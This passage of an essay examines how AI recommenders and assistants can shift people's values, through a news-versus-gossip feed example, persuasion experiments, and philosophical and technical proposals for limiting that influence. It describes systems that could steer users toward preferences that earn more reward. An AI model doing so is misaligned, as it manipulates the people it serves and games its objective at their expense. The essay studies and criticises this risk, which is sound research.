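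A third system serves whatever she values each month, much as a recommender system trained on clicks does. It also sends gossip if it plans far enough ahead. After three months, gossip has earned 6 and news would have earned 9. Both reach 12 after four months, and gossip is ahead from then on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of values and cannot return from the second to the first. If the second set allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will move the person to it. A system that looks only one step ahead has a different problem, because it ignores later effects such as people coming to distrust a feed whose clickbait pleased them at first.

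The 60 in the table also depends on a number that can't be inferred from her choices. Comparisons would show a gap of 1 in favour of news now and 5 in favour of gossip later. If she later valued news at −4 and gossip at 1, the gap would still be 5 and she would make the same choices. But the gossip year would total only 3 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 15, so the system would send news. This arbitrary constant is harmless in ordinary RLHF, but it matters once the system can influence which constant applies.

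We could instead judge the feed by the values she would have had without it. If these stayed at 3 and 2, the system would send news. If she would have lost interest in news by July anyway, the system would switch to gossip then, which a system tied to her present values would not do. But nobody can observe the life she would have led without the feed. This rule also doesn't count an improvement in someone's values as a benefit. A tutor who taught a pupil to love mathematics would have to judge the lessons by the tastes the pupil would have had without them.

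Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every reachable set of values. In the reader's case, the result depends on what she would read if the system did nothing. If she would read nothing, which scores 0, every mixture of news and gossip passes, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. If she would read a newspaper full of news, replacing even one month of it with gossip lowers the total by her present values from 36 to 35, so the system may only copy the newspaper. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings the rule would permit only inaction.

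### What AI persuasion has changed so far

There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

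In the first experiment, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still fell 4.1 points short of it. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without that restriction and about 12 with it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

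The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those from the first three experiments who replied, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

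These experiments show a large short-term change in policy opinions, a small lasting one, and a temporary change in donations, but they didn't measure values. The AI models were told to persuade by giving information, so many people may have changed their beliefs about what a policy would do while wanting the same things as before. Someone who comes to support a sugar tax after reading about diabetes may care about health as much as before. The same applies to the 2025 experiments that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises, in which AI agents persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts.

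But a 14-minute conversation is very different from months with a feed, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that repeated conversations still need testing. Some evidence on longer exposure comes from a randomised study cited by Kanwal and Tran, in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So a platform can affect its users' attitudes over time. The study doesn't show that participants' values changed, and Facebook's ranking algorithm was only one of the things they gave up.

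### Preferences adapted to poor options

People's circumstances shape their preferences even without AI, sometimes in ways that make us doubt whether to act on those preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster took his title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The fox's preference changed without his noticing, because the grapes were out of reach. He hadn't learned anything about the grapes or deliberately trained himself to want less, as a Stoic might.

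Elster suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If he has learned something by comparing the two, he should still prefer the city after he moves back. If his preference changes back as soon as he returns, he had probably only adapted to the options he had.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was more concerned with what people end up accepting. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in India who had come to regard poor nutrition, unequal pay or violence at home as normal. A policy that aimed only to satisfy their preferences would leave these conditions unchanged. Nussbaum therefore proposed a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them. Unlike Elster, who examined how a preference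 arose, Nussbaum judged a person's situation by a standard that doesn't depend on her preferences.

Both accounts could be used to justify a system that ignores what people say. Two women might each tell an assistant that they would rather look after their children than have a paid job, one because she gave up on finding work after years of rejections and the other because she has always preferred to be at home. An assistant that treats the preference as adaptive insults the second woman, but taking it at face value may fail the first. The developer can't claim a neutral view either, since his own preferences also formed among limited options.

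Nussbaum answered the charge of paternalism by proposing to guarantee opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. A person with plenty of food may still choose to fast. An assistant can often tell people about opportunities and leave the choice to them. A low-income student who has given up on college will never ask about the Pell Grant, but a college admissions assistant could tell her about it anyway. If she still isn't interested once she knows she could afford to go, there is more reason to believe that she doesn't want to. Telling her is less intrusive than deciding for her, though one message may not undo years of resignation.

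### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so developers should regulate the influence. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
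- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person should approve of what happened.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

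The reader with the feed shows why one constraint wouldn't be enough. After a year of gossip, she values gossip at 6, so she would approve of the year. Epistemic integrity would rule the year out only if the gossip left her with relevant false beliefs. Bounded influence is most likely to stop the feed. Her value for news fell by 2 and her value for gossip rose by 4, and a limit of 1 would forbid this total shift of 6.

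But the formula for bounded influence has two faults. Kanwal and Tran intend one part of it to limit the speed of change, but that part limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it would forbid a large change however slowly it happened. The formula also compares *average* preferences. A feed with an even chance of raising or lowering her taste for gossip by 4 would have no average effect, so it would pass, even though it was certain to change her. Better formulas could fix both faults, and Kanwal and Tran present theirs as a starting point that leaves the baseline, the measure of distance and the limits for others to choose.

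Choosing the baseline is harder. For the student who has given up on college, the baseline may be a life in which she never applies, so a strict limit would protect the preference that Elster and Nussbaum distrust. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Developers would have to decide which preferences those are, which again risks paternalism.

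### Whether innate dispositions would give a fixed target

A more general argument against value learning is that it has no fixed target, because the system can change the values it is meant to learn. If a system's goal is to satisfy whatever people value, it can succeed by making them value something easy to provide. Its goal would stay the same even though people's values had changed.

A system can still learn values that change. People keep up with their friends' changing tastes, and they influence those tastes without aiming to make their friends easier to please. The argument is strongest for a system that has great influence and that nobody can later correct. The persuasion experiments give no sign that one conversation has that much influence, but they can't rule it out for years of daily use.

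One remedy is to fix the target at the values people held before AI systems could alter them. This would give one generation permanent authority over its descendants. A system whose target was fixed at American views of marriage in 1996 would still be using the 27% figure. Averaging people's values over a long period would only delay the problem, because a system with enough time could still shift the average.

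Innate dispositions look more promising, because they change far more slowly than opinions. For example, a system could follow people's current values where these are clear, and use their innate dispositions to choose between the futures it could lead them to. This might exclude some extreme outcomes, such as a population that no longer cared about its children.

A shared human nature wouldn't settle the reader's case. Curiosity about events and interest in other people's lives are probably both part of human nature, but neither determines whether she should value news and gossip at 3 and 2 or at 1 and 6. A feed can change these weights without removing either interest. A shared disposition may even make people easier to influence, since a feed that exploits an appetite for gossip will work on almost everyone.

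Developers would also have to leave out dispositions such as hostility to outsiders, and even the ones they kept might change. If gene editing could one day alter them, developers would have to specify the human genome as of a particular time, which would again give one generation authority over all later ones.
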